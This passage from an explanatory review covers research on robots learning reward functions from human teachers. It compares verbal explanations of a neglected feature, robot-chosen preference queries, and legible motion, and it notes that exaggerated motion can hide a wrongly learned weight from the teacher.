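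Much of this advantage came from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it could assume that the person was concentrating on the laptop and give less weight to how they handled everything else. When the researchers removed this assumption, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation may therefore have helped the robot interpret the demonstrations more than it helped people give better ones.

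The explanation's wording was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance while others kept the arm as far away as they could. The explanation did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the run, and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked the run found it easier to improve an existing path than to think about an abstract feature.

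The experiment does not show that words work better than well-chosen examples. The robot performed its learned behavior without selecting a scene that would make its mistake obvious. The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. A fairer test would compare explanations that are sometimes wrong with runs in scenes chosen to reveal the learned weights.

### Choosing the behavior and explaining it

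A follow-up experiment in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) combined words with chosen behavior. The robot showed two simulated paths and asked which one the person preferred. When the robot accounts for its uncertainty about the distance to a person, it tends to choose paths that differ in that distance, so it learns more about the missing weight from the answer.

Twelve people answered ten questions about each of two tasks in four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot used its knowledge of the neglected feature to choose the paths and whether it named the feature. Each change helped the robot recover the right reward function (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's workload, while the choice of paths did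 not affect workload.

A robot can use words and behavior together, as long as the paths it shows match its question. If it asks about the distance to a person but shows two paths with the same distance, the answer is useless. If the paths differ in several ways, the person may choose between them for another reason.

Focusing on one feature for too long can also cause problems. Merker and colleagues ran simulations with one neglected feature and, as in their first experiment with people, correctly told the robot which feature it was. When the robot always told people what to focus on, it learned quickly at first, but its performance later declined. The answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was similarly unsure "how much to prioritize" the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot widen the person's attention as it learns,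 but they have not tested when it should do so.

The study measured what the robot learned from the questions but not what people learned about the robot, and the two can differ. In *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), questions chosen only to inform the robot showed people no more about its learning than random questions did. When the robot chose questions that would also reveal what it had learned, it learned efficiently and kept people informed.

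### A wrong goal or a wrong weight

Legible motion can expose a wrong goal while there is still time to stop the robot, but it can hide a wrong weight. In the earlier coffee example, a robot with a closeness weight of 2 passes the laptop at 1 unit, while a robot that has mistakenly learned a weight of 0.25 passes at half a unit. Suppose the laptop is to the left of the path and the robot swings right to show that it is heading for the right-hand side of the table. The wrongly taught robot might now pass the laptop at 1 unit, as a correctly taught one normally would. The teacher would then see no mistake to correct until a later trip, when the destination is obvious and the robot takes the direct route. Limiting how much the robot exaggerates its motion would make this less likely but would not rule it out.

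Selected examples can expose the wrong weight before that trip. The robot searches for scenes that reveal the weights it has learned, which it can do without detecting a mistake. If those weights are wrong, its ordinary best behavior in these scenes can look wrong to the teacher. The scenes should also cover the robot's different strategies. None of these experiments tested whether showing teachers such scenes improves their corrections.

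A robot can name a neglected feature only if it can detect that it is uncertain about it. Suppose every demonstration passed the laptop at the same short distance because the table was too crowded to go around. Because the distance hardly varied, the method that Merker and colleagues use could treat it as the teacher's deliberate choice, and the robot would not ask about the laptop. On a table with more room, it would still carry the coffee too close, and the teacher could see the mistake.
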